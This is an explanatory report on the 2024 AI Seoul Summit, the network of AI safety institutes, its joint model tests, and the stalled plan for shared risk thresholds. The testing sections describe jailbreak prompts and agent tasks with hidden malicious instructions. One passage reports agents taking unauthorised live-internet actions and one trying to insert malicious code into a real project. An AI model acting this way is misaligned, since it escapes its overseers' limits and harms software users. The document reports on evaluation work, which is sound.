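# The AI Seoul Summit of May 2024: what governments agreed, what came of it, and how it related to the company safety commitments

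## What governments agreed at Seoul, and how firmly

The United Kingdom and the Republic of Korea co-hosted the AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. It followed the AI Safety Summit of November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England, where 28 countries and the European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration. They accepted that frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models and systems at a given time, could do serious and even catastrophic harm, and they resolved to work together to understand and address the risks. Britain and the United States each used the Bletchley summit to announce an AI safety institute, a government-backed body that tests advanced models and studies their risks.

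At Seoul, governments agreed on the Seoul Declaration, its annex (the Seoul Statement of Intent), and the Seoul Ministerial Statement. Sixteen AI companies separately signed voluntary pledges called the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Two undertakings in the government texts are concrete enough to compare with later events. One concerns an international network of AI safety institutes, and the other concerns thresholds, which are points set in advance at which a model's risks require further action.

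### A short summit with a wider agenda

The organisers always billed Seoul as a "mini summit" ahead of a larger gathering in France, according to a Reuters story of 29 April 2024, carried by Daily Sabah as *Second global AI safety summit faces thorny questions, less crowd* (2024). President Yoon Suk Yeol and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak chaired a virtual leaders' session on 21 May. The next day the two countries' technology ministers, Lee Jong-ho and Michelle Donelan, chaired a ministerial session in Seoul. Reuters had expected far fewer leaders and ministers than at Bletchley, and attendance fell. The Canadian and Dutch governments had told Reuters they would not attend, but both countries were listed among the ministerial signatories.

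Bletchley had been about safety. *The AI Seoul Summit*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Yoon opened the Seoul summit by promising to widen the discussion to "innovation and inclusivity". Innovation here means investment, a healthy AI industry and access to computing resources for small firms and universities. Inclusivity means sharing the benefits with poorer countries and vulnerable groups, and reflecting the world's languages and cultures in the technology. Safety still took up the most space in the ministers' statement, with six numbered paragraphs, compared with four for innovation and three for inclusivity.

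The three texts, which appear together in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), compare as follows.

| Text | Date | Signatories | Subject | Main undertaking | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration | 21 May 2024 | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU | Aims for safe, innovative and inclusive AI | Support AI safety institutes and strive to promote cooperation between them | None |
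| Statement of Intent | 21 May 2024 | The same 11 parties | Cooperation in AI safety science | A "shared ambition to develop" a network of institutes | None |
| Ministerial Statement | 22 May 2024 | Ministers of 27 countries and the EU | Safety, innovation and inclusivity in more detail | A plan to identify thresholds for severe risk | Proposals before the French summit, early 2025 |

The eleven parties to the Declaration and the Statement of Intent were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Republic of Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. The same eleven had met on the second day of the Bletchley summit and issued a joint plan on testing (UK government, *Safety Testing*, 2023). *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes the summits as running on two tracks, a large one that includes China and a smaller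 one of US allies.

All ten countries from the first day signed the Ministerial Statement, and seventeen more joined them: Chile, India, Indonesia, Israel, Kenya, Mexico, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Spain, Switzerland, Türkiye, Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates. Compared with the signatories in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the list adds Mexico and New Zealand and omits Brazil, Ireland and China.

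China signed neither the Seoul Declaration nor the Ministerial Statement. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, reports that China refrained from signing the Declaration. But CSIS notes that the hosts had invited China only to the ministers' meeting, so it may never have had that choice. Chinese government representatives came to Seoul and joined the ministers' discussion of safety, but China did not sign the Ministerial Statement, as Landi (2024) reported the same day in *Nations agree to develop shared risk thresholds for AI*. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *South Korea's Tech Prowess Takes Centre Stage at AI Seoul Summit* reports that Chinese representatives signed it, but the official list of signatories contradicts this. China did sign at the next summit, in Paris in 2025.

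### What the leaders declared, and what they had said before

In the third of the Declaration's nine paragraphs, the leaders recognised the importance of "interoperability between AI governance frameworks", meaning national rules that may differ but still let developers and regulators work across borders. They also backed the Hiroshima Process code of conduct, a 2023 G7 code for AI developers, and noted the company commitments. In the fourth paragraph, they supported efforts to create or expand safety institutes and welcomed the Statement of Intent, which sets out the details.

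The governments were more definite about participation. They wrote that because AI will affect every state, "we will actively include a wide range of international stakeholders" in conversations about governing it. They also aimed to strengthen cooperation through the UN, the G7, the G20, the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy economies) and the Council of Europe.

Much of this repeats Bletchley, where governments had already endorsed risk-based policy, human rights, help for developing countries, work through existing international bodies and the special responsibility of frontier developers. They had also resolved to support "an internationally inclusive network of scientific research on frontier AI safety". The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) reports that participants discussed interoperability at length too, but it was not in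 the Bletchley Declaration. Leaders added it to the text they signed at Seoul. The other real addition on the first day was institutional, because the research network in the Bletchley text had no obvious members, while by May 2024 several governments had safety institutes, or were setting them up, and could connect them.

More of what governments agreed on the second day was new. At Bletchley, they had expressed general concern about biotechnology, cybersecurity and loss of control. At Seoul, ministers described particular capabilities that could pose severe risks, such as giving non-state actors meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons, and put a date on their plan for thresholds.

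They also continued work begun at Bletchley, where governments had agreed to support a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI. The British government commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, to chair the writing group, with an advisory panel drawn from the participating countries. The interim version, the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, came out as the Seoul summit opened. Ima Bello of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, told Computer Weekly that governments at Seoul welcomed it unanimously (*AI Seoul Summit review*). The ministers' written language was more reserved. They "note" the publication, "resolve" to work together on future reports, and look forward to the final version before the French summit.

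### Telling a promise from a pleasantry

None of the three texts is a treaty, and the Washington Times (2024) reported that the Seoul agreements "were not binding". The UK government published the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024) as a "policy paper", and none of the texts provides for ratification, outside monitoring or consequences if a government does nothing. *Guide to climate negotiations terminology* (Duvic-Paoli, Madariaga and colleagues, 2024) explains that political declarations in UN climate diplomacy are generally not legally binding either.

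A political promise can still be firm or soft, depending on who is to act and by what date, what verb it uses for the action, and how an outsider could tell whether the action happened.

Most readers misjudge the verbs in summit texts. Researchers at the University of Toronto have scored G7 governments on their summit promises since 1996, and their rules are in the Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026). They count a sentence as a commitment only if it is discrete, precise, politically binding and about the future, and if it binds the signatories themselves. "Agree", "pledge", "will" and "intend to" qualify. "Note", "welcome" and "look forward to" do not, and neither do general statements of aspiration. "Support" depends on the context. The Toronto group wrote these rules for the G7, G20 and BRICS, but the Seoul texts are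 the same sort of document.

Duvic-Paoli and colleagues write that negotiators in climate talks who "take note" of a report acknowledge that it exists without approving its contents. They also write that "may" leaves the actor free to do nothing, and that "as appropriate" weakens any verb it accompanies.

Much of the Seoul language fails this standard. "Shall", the usual word for a treaty obligation, appears in none of the three texts. Governments used their strongest verbs for aims that nobody was likely to oppose. A plain "we will" appears only once in the Declaration, in the sentence on including stakeholders. In the Ministerial Statement, governments are "committed" to easier access to AI resources, to AI education and to advances in the technology. In the six safety paragraphs they mostly recognise, acknowledge, affirm and encourage, and their firmest verb is "plan".

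### Two press releases set against the texts

On the summit's first day, the UK government announced the result in *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes*, writing that the agreement "has committed nations to work together to launch" the network. The leaders' own text expressed only a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners".

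All eleven parties signed, so it is clear who is acting. But they articulate an ambition, which looks like aspiration rather than commitment under the Toronto rules. They set no date. An outsider could later see whether some network existed, but could hardly tell whether it was the promised one, because the leaders named no members or host. The press office also made the wording on sharing information about models firmer. In its release, cooperation "will include" such sharing, while in the Statement of Intent the steps "may include" it, and only "as appropriate". Elsewhere in the same annex the language is firmer. The parties "intend to coordinate" their efforts and "report progress", though they did not specify to whom or when.

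The second day followed the same pattern. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* presents countries as "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". The ministers wrote only that they "plan to collaborate" with companies, civil society and academia "to identify thresholds", with "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the French summit. That sentence does not describe the thresholds as shared, and a later meeting could consider the proposals and then drop them.

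British officials also gave the accurate version one paragraph further down, where they wrote that countries had "set the ambition of developing proposals". Press reports mostly repeated the stronger version. Landi described an agreement to create shared thresholds, and Computer Weekly described governments as setting "red lines" in the headline of *AI Seoul Summit*, its article on the second day. The stronger version then entered the policy literature. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) says it was "agreed in Seoul" that states should define risk thresholds and agree on responses to them, although the ministers had promised no common responses.

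Even in its actual wording, the threshold plan is the easier of the two undertakings to check. "Plan" is close to "intend to", which the Toronto researchers accept. The ministers also said who they would work with, what they would produce and by when. But they called the date only an "ambition", so if no proposals appeared before the French summit, a government lawyer could describe that as an unmet ambition rather than a broken promise. Anyone could still see that the proposals were missing, and could fairly ask why.

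### What critics and defenders made of it

In April 2024, the month before the summit, Martha Bennett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Reuters that it would be "difficult to move beyond what was agreed at Bletchley Park". After the first day, Computer Weekly wrote in *AI Seoul Summit* that the Declaration "primarily reiterates" Bletchley commitments, with some additions. In its report on the second day, the magazine wrote that the Ministerial Statement "lacked specificity". The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada objected that the commitments were voluntary and had no clear regulatory targets or criteria for assessing safety.

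Matt Davies of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told Computer Weekly that if governments left accountability mechanisms until later, they could end up with rules that industry had largely written and no leverage to change them. He also thought the summit had not necessarily fixed Bletchley's shortage of civil society and trade union voices.

Commentators disagreed about the wider agenda. CSIS saw some merit in the complaint that extra topics had diluted what made the first summit distinctive. Adam Cantwell-Corn of the campaign group Connected by Data thought the wider agenda was the main good thing about Seoul, because it brought in harms that people already knew about. But his evidence was a new British research grant programme rather than anything in the three texts.

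Seoul was bound to look small beside Bletchley, but its defenders judge it as an interim summit. In CSIS's view, it kept up momentum, and the Statement of Intent marked the point when the idea of a safety institute became an international effort. Bello called the cooperation between institutes "a very practical outcome", but said the network would need some kind of coordinator. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, also treats Seoul as an interim summit that advanced Bletchley's aims.

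Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) argue most fully, in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, that regular meetings give governments and companies dates to work towards. Seoul set several such dates. The companies were to publish their safety frameworks before the French summit, and the final scientific report and the threshold proposals were also meant to be ready by then. The US Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, announced a further plan during the summit that was not in the agreed texts, which was to convene the institutes in San Francisco later in 2024, according to KEI's *Major Commitments Launched at the AI Seoul Summit*.

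This is a good argument for holding summits, but a weaker one for the texts that governments signed at Seoul. Velasco and colleagues' list of the series' early achievements includes the Bletchley Declaration, the company commitments and the scientific report that Bengio, one of their co-authors, chairs, but none of the three government texts from Seoul.

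## The network of AI safety institutes: promise and record

The network was one of the weaker promises made at Seoul. Leaders stated an ambition to create it but set no date, host or list of members. Governments still set it up six months later. It is harder to judge how much the network has done since. The best measure is the list of possible joint activities that the leaders included in the Statement of Intent.

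### What the Statement of Intent contains

The annex takes up about a page in the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). The leaders open by affirming that cooperation on AI safety science matters and should rest on "openness, transparency, and reciprocity". In paragraph 2 they commend efforts to create and expand safety institutes. They then acknowledge that policy needs reliable and reproducible evidence (2.1), and say they intend to let shared assessments such as the International AI Safety Report guide and align their policies, "where appropriate" (2.2). In 2.3 they aim for "complementarity and interoperability" in technical methods, meaning that one institute should be able to use another's test results.

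Paragraph 2.4 is the nearest thing to a work plan, though the word "may" makes every item optional. Governments could draw on existing initiatives, build up each other's capacity for research, testing and guidance, and share information about models' capabilities, limitations and risks. They could also monitor harms and safety incidents, exchange or jointly create evaluations and datasets, set up shared technical resources, and promote research security, which roughly means protecting sensitive work from theft or misuse.

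Paragraph 2.5 contains the firmer language on coordinating and reporting progress, along with an intention to promote international standards. Paragraph 3 sets out the ambition for a network. The next day, in paragraph 1.6 of the Ministerial Statement, the larger group of governments set out plans to share best practices and evaluation datasets through their institutes and to collaborate on safety testing guidelines.

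### Ten members and eleven signatories

The United States led the work of setting up the network and chose its members before it first met. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* reports that Germany and Italy were potential members because they had signed the Statement of Intent. In September 2024, however, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and Secretary of State Antony Blinken named Kenya, which had signed only the Ministerial Statement, as the last member for the time being. The network's ten members are therefore Kenya and every signatory of the Statement of Intent except Germany and Italy.

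France has its own seat alongside the EU's, so EU membership alone does not explain why Germany and Italy have none. Having an institute may matter more than having signed at Seoul. Germany's National Security Council decided to create one only in June 2026 (Wählisch 2026, *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*), and four cities were still competing to host it in September. The network's official list in July 2026 had the same ten members as at the start.

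Those ten first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the US institute as chair. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) explicitly built on the Seoul annex and described itself as a forum for technical expertise. Members planned to work on research, testing, guidance (including shared approaches to interpreting test results) and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. They also agreed that AI risk assessments should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible, but put off the harder task of deciding how to conduct them.

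The founding announcement came with more than $11 million. NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network*, from the American standards agency that houses the US institute, breaks the sum down:

- The United States designated $3.8 million through its development agency, USAID.
- Korea promised $1.8 million a year for four years, and Australia about $1.4 million a year.
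- Two foundations and an industry-backed safety fund pledged $4.25 million between them.

The total matches the headline figure if it includes only one year of the Korean and Australian money. Funders pledged the full sum mainly for research on synthetic content, such as AI-generated sexual images and impersonations, not for joint testing.

### Three joint tests

The network ran a pilot test before it met. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone can download, on public benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with a scoring method. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that on a set of school mathematics problems, the model initially scored 89.9% in Singapore's test and 96.4% in the American one, although both teams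 had given it the same worked examples. The teams exchanged code and output logs and traced the gap to differences in how their software extracted answers and limited the length of the model's reasoning. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

On a reading test that included unanswerable questions, the American team scored Llama at 82.7 out of 100, Singapore's at 77.5 and Britain's at 73.3. The scores differed largely because the Americans had put more work into their instructions to the model, not because of a bug. The US institute also ran a test in fourteen languages, and Llama did best in English. Members acknowledged that two of the benchmarks were probably too easy to distinguish good models from each other. Their aim was to study how to test together, not to learn anything new about Llama's safety.

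The second exercise dealt more directly with safety. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it (Singapore AISI, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*, 2025) and published first findings in February 2025. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. Participants tested whether the safeguards of two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, held against prompts in ten languages. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards.

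On average, one model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time and the other 73.7%, though the participants did not disclose which was which. Safeguards in languages other than English were usually slightly weaker. They were weakest against jailbreaking, where at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in other languages.

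Vij and colleagues also had a third model grade the answers, and compared its grades with those of human reviewers. The grades differed for 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15% of the Telugu ones. Often the tested model had given a warning and then the harmful content, and the grading model treated the warning as sufficient. Most languages had few reviewers, and each language was tested in only one run, so small differences between languages mean little.

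In July 2025 members met in Vancouver and published a third exercise, on agents, AI systems that plan and use software tools to carry out a task. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. In one kind of task, a user asks the agent to post some tweets from a file, one of which contains a password. A safe agent leaves it out or asks first. Other tasks were openly malicious, or hid a malicious instruction in a file that the agent had to read. The tools only simulated their effects, so no real money or data was at risk.

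The agents did badly. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that one model behaved safely in at most about 57% of tasks in any language, and the other in at most about 35%. The best rates in the earlier conversational exercise were around 99%. The tasks and models differed, so the comparison is only a rough sign that agents are harder to make safe. Grading models disagreed with human reviewers in about 23% and 28% of cases, which is a problem for automating such tests.

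Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two more models on a separate set of hacking tasks. Faults in the test environment turned up in 13% to 40% of the tasks that the models failed, so the scores may understate what the models can do. But doubling the models' computing allowance per attempt barely raised their success rate.

The United States is not listed as a participant in the second or third exercise, although the Australian Department of Industry lists it as attending the Vancouver meeting. No fourth exercise seems to have taken place by December 2026.

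### A new name and a first piece of guidance

The members met in San Diego in December 2025, hosted by the US centre. There they renamed their network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

Two months later they published eight points of consensus, listed in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Few evaluators would object to any of them. They include setting clear objectives, making results reproducible, reporting uncertainty and considering different languages. The open questions are more informative. Members and industry had not settled whether evaluations should use "risk models", which are accounts of how the thing measured could lead to real harm.

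The network issued its first joint guidance when it met in Seoul in July 2026. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is a manual for outside evaluators who run existing tests and use software to grade the answers. To deal with the trouble from the 2024 pilot, it advises evaluators always to score answers in the same way, but says that how far they standardise prompts depends on their purpose. Someone who wants to know the most a model can do may have to tune the prompts to that model. The manual also recommends checking a sample of the automated grades against human judgement, which was a lesson of the second exercise.

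The guidance is narrow in scope. It leaves out agents, attempts to break safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, and studies of whether a model helps people do things they otherwise could not. A government worried about biological weapons or loss of control would want most of those. The guidance also leaves out the interpretation of results, which the network named as a priority at its founding. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that further guidance will focus particularly on agents.

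### Why "safety" left the name

Two member governments had already dropped "safety" from the names of their own institutes. On 14 February 2025 Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, wrote to a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyber-attacks and crimes including fraud and child sexual abuse (Kyle, 2025). In June the United States turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complaining of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security".

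Critics called this a retreat. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported that the British institute would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech, though Kyle insisted its work would not change. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics*, saw the American change as a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competition. MacKenzie, by contrast, argued in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that the US institute's core mission had continued under a new name.

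The network also dropped "safety" from its name in December, as reported in MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025). The official explanation was a "re-focus" on measurement, which has considerable merit because the joint tests had been about method from the beginning. The current US administration is also willing to work on measurement with other countries. The United States did not take part in two exercises, but it then hosted the San Diego meeting, and the 2026 guidance builds on a NIST draft. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) lists the American aims as promoting innovation, reflecting American values and countering authoritarian influence.

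In 2024 the network's members wanted a shared basis for assessing risk, but by 2026 they could not agree on whether an evaluation needs a theory of harm. The narrower programme may well have kept the United States involved, but it moved the network away from the reason governments had given for wanting it. Not every member followed the change of name, and the Singaporean and Canadian institutes still had "safety" in theirs in July 2026.

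### The record against paragraph 2.4

| Step that governments "may" take | Public record to December 2026 | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Use existing initiatives | Tests drew on public benchmarks; guidance builds on NIST's draft | Done |
| Strengthen each other's capacity | Institutes ran, translated and debugged tests together | Partly done |
| Share information about models | Joint results, with most models anonymous | Partly done |
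| Monitor harms and incidents | No joint scheme in the network's main public statements | No public record |
| Exchange or create evaluations and datasets | Three joint tests; over 6,000 newly translated prompts | Done |
| Set up shared technical resources | Common use of British and Singaporean testing software | Partly done |
| Promote research security | No joint work in the network's main public statements | No public record |

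The network's record is strongest on evaluations and datasets. Participants placed the multilingual test sets in a public software repository, and Kenya and France contributed their own tasks to the third exercise. It is harder to give the network full credit for building capacity, because nobody has published evidence of what the smaller institutes can do now that they could not do before.

Other evaluators can learn a lot about testing from the joint reports, but rather little about any particular model. Institutes may share more in private, but outsiders cannot check whether they do.

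The mission statement and the official accounts of the San Francisco, San Diego and Seoul meetings do not list incident monitoring or research security as joint tasks. Individual institutes have done related work. In July 2026, agents that the British institute was testing took unauthorised actions on the live internet, and one tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. Wählisch recounts that the institute disclosed this itself and set out to change its practices. A network that monitored incidents would collect such cases from all its members.

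### Testing by permission

The network is a technical forum and cannot order a company to hand over a model, fix a fault or delay a release. The British institute cannot either, although it does much of the best-known testing before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through this testing, but point out that it relies on developers' goodwill and that only legislation could change this. Wählisch also warns that an institute that criticises a company too forcefully may lose access to the company's next model, while the company can cite the government's testing without disclosing what the testers found.

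In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British institute until US agencies had reviewed them, so the companies' goodwill was not enough to guarantee the institute access. The White House wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before partners saw the models, according to a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Kelly (2026) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month.

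The United States, which had founded the network, was therefore restricting the access of Britain, which coordinated it. The members' mission statement does not require them to share models, or even to consult each other before cutting off access. Washington reversed the request in October, after access had been in doubt for 17 days. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) took this as a sign of a softer line on international safety work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri concluded that the British institute could no longer take access for granted.

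## Shared risk thresholds: promise and record

Ministers hoped to have proposals for thresholds ready before the Paris summit of February 2025, but there is no public sign that they ever had a joint proposal to consider. Experts have since made considerable progress on what thresholds could look like, and in 2026 some governments returned to the subject, mostly in different groupings and with different aims.

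### What the ministers planned

The plan appears in four paragraphs of the Ministerial Statement, which the Australian Government published in full. In paragraph 1.2, ministers acknowledged that they had a role in identifying thresholds. In paragraph W3, near the end, they set themselves the tasks of finding the level at which risk "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations" and defining the capabilities that could pose such risks.

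The wording about mitigations requires assessors to judge the risk a model would pose without its safeguards. A model could therefore cross the threshold and still be fit for release if its developer had added strong enough safeguards. Ministers did not specify what should happen in the case where a threshold matters most, when no safeguards are strong enough.

In paragraphs 1.3 and 1.4, ministers named two dangers. One is a model that could help non-state actors with chemical or biological weapons. The other is a model that could evade human oversight by getting around safeguards, manipulating and deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without permission. For oversight, ministers wrote of a model's "capability or propensity", which includes what it tends to do, whereas for weapons they wrote only of capability. Neither paragraph covers cyber-attacks, although governments had raised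 cybersecurity at Bletchley.

Ministers also listed what an assessor may consider:

- the model's capabilities, limitations and propensities
- its safeguards, and how well they withstand attack
- foreseeable uses and misuses
- the setting and wider system in which people use it, and its reach

The checklist is sensible but has no scale for severity, so two governments could both read it correctly, apply it to the same model, and still disagree about whether the risk was severe.

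### Compute, capability and risk

The UK government's press release used "risk thresholds" to refer to the whole plan, including capabilities. Specialists use the term more narrowly. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) sorts thresholds by what they measure.

A compute threshold is a cutoff based on the amount of calculation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations to identify general-purpose models with systemic risk. Training compute is easy to measure and outsiders can check it, but it is a rough guide to danger because developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with less compute.

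A capability threshold is something a model can do. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) cites one from Amazon, which a model reaches if it would enable a moderately skilled person to find valuable new software vulnerabilities and automate attacks on them. Evaluators can test for that, at least roughly, but the result does not show how likely an attack is, since that also depends on how many people would try and how good the defences are. Schuett and colleagues include the matching mitigations in their definition of a capability threshold, and reserve "red line" for a capability that is unacceptable whatever the mitigations.

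A risk threshold, in the narrow sense, is a likelihood and severity of harm. The usual example, repeated in the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, comes from aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration limits failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely to one in a billion per flight-hour. At exactly that rate, a fleet flying 50 million hours a year would have such a failure about once every 20 years on average. Regulators can use a number like this because flight-hours are easy to count, the failure is clearly defined, and engineers have long records of how parts break.

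Frontier AI has none of these advantages yet. According to the OECD's summary of a February 2025 meeting in Paris, experts pointed out that the systems are new and constantly changing, that there is little data on past incidents, and that a general-purpose model has no single use whose risks one could estimate. It is also unclear what unit should replace the flight-hour. Counting conversations, for example, would give a request for a recipe the same weight as a request for help with a pathogen.

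Some participants objected that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss its risk thresholds. That is a fair answer to the complaint about novelty, since a regulator who waits for a long record of disasters acts too late. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about generality, because a general-purpose model, unlike a reactor, may do thousands of different jobs.

Jackson and colleagues suggest a way to start without much accident data, which is to build a Bayesian network, a map of causes and effects in which each item's probability depends on the items that lead to it. For phishing, these would include how convincing the AI's messages are, how well it picks and studies its targets, how much of the attack it automates, and how well defences hold. Analysts would estimate the probabilities from tests and other evidence, and revise them as new evidence arrived. They would still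 have to guess some of the numbers, but other people could see and dispute the guesses. Jackson and colleagues offer this as a method and do not propose a definitive threshold.

### What 166 experts thought

The OECD and academic partners did the most substantial work that followed the ministers' plan. The OECD held a public consultation from 26 July to 1 October 2024, in which 45 people answered six open questions. Schuett and colleagues also surveyed experts between mid-September and mid-October. Of the 379 experts they invited, 166 took part, rating 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

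| Statement | Mean agreement |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Government authorities should be able to enforce thresholds | 1.46 |
| A lack of reliable risk estimates makes risk thresholds hard to set and evaluate | 1.23 |
| The limits of current evaluations make capability thresholds hard to set and evaluate | 1.21 |
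| Thresholds should be internationally harmonised | 1.14 |
| Panels of many stakeholders should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| Some thresholds should be defined by training compute | 0.28 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| Companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The experts supported having both capability thresholds (1.13) and risk thresholds (1.07), but were much less sure how binding a risk threshold should be. Their average answer on whether crossing one should automatically block a model's release was 0.00, mainly because they did not trust current methods of estimating risk. They only moderately supported stating thresholds in numbers (0.62), and about a third neither agreed nor disagreed. Jackson and colleagues, by contrast, think thresholds should be quantitative, so that people can tell when a model is getting close to one.

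Company respondents often differed from the rest. They averaged 0.5, against 1.33 for everyone else, on whether a company that crosses a capability threshold should notify an independent public body. They were also less worried about the limits of evaluations. In the consultation, 26 of the 45 participants thought compute thresholds should complement other kinds of threshold rather than stand alone. One participant objected to risk thresholds, saying that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability".

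These figures support the ministers' plan less strongly than they seem to. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that they did not ask whether thresholds were a good idea, so the survey may have implied that they were. Among respondents who gave a location, about 61% lived in the United States, the United Kingdom or France. The ministers who made the plan also represented countries such as Kenya, Indonesia and Chile, and the survey is little help in judging what experts there would accept.

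### A side event in Paris

On 7 February 2025, a few days before leaders met for the Paris summit, the British institute and the OECD held a two-hour session outside the city on thresholds. The programme, in the OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI*, lists the session as an official side event and links it to the ambition in the Ministerial Statement. The organisers hoped it would "ultimately facilitate greater international consensus" on assessing risk.

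The OECD presented its survey, and two panels followed. The first panel included specialists in nuclear safety and aerospace, along with representatives of the EU's AI Office, an industry forum and a risk-management group. The second panel had representatives of Google DeepMind, Meta, the British institute and the evaluation group Humane Intelligence. The programme lists no minister and no item for considering a government proposal.

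According to the OECD, participants agreed that companies were already setting capability thresholds for much the same dangers, namely chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyber-attacks and AI autonomy. But several participants found it hard to translate a capability into a level of risk. If a model passes a biology test, someone still has to work out how much more likely that makes an attack. Others warned against groupthink, and against holding every danger to the same standard when there is far better evidence about cybercrime than about autonomous AI.

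They also recognised that a threshold is partly a value judgement about how safe is safe enough, and that putting a number on it can hide this. At the end, the organisers still listed what actions should follow when a model crosses a threshold as an open question. This was a fair summary of the state of the field, but it fell far short of the proposals ministers had wanted by then.

The leaders' statement in Paris set no thresholds either, and Britain and the United States did not sign it. Jackson and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that nobody had published a single authoritative and universally accepted set of thresholds of the kind governments had sought at Seoul. Their finding does not rule out a partial proposal that never won acceptance, but neither they nor the OECD mention one.

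### Why the plan stalled

One explanation is that the French hosts had other priorities. They called their meeting the AI Action Summit, and the OECD's programme lists safety as a working group within a track on trust. This helps to explain why thresholds ended up at a side event. But ministers had already used that name in the text they agreed at Seoul, so they should have expected a different kind of summit. Ministers also didn't need the hosts' permission to write proposals during the nine months between the two summits, or to publish them afterwards.

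American policy also changed in January 2025, when President Trump rescinded the executive order that had imposed requirements on companies training models with more than 10²⁶ operations. After that, proposing any compute threshold would have meant asking the United States to adopt internationally a measure it had just abandoned at home.

Weak measurement is a better explanation, and the survey supports it, but it explains only the absence of numerical risk thresholds. Governments could not responsibly have announced a one-in-a-billion limit for AI in early 2025, because nobody could have shown whether a model met it. However, the EU had already put a compute threshold into law, and companies had written capability thresholds using the same imperfect evaluations. Ministers had also set themselves the easier task of defining dangerous capabilities, and they could have published a provisional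 list with the uncertain parts marked.

The survey also suggests a dispute about who should set thresholds. The experts did not want either companies or governments to set them alone, and were neutral (−0.03) on the two setting them together. They favoured broad panels, but the ministers did not create one or name a lead government, secretariat or drafting group.

The threshold plan had a target date, but nobody was responsible for meeting it, and this probably did the plan the most damage. By contrast, the scientific report begun at Bletchley had a chair and a writing group, and it came out before the Paris summit. The network of institutes had the United States as its convener.

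### Governments return to the subject in 2026

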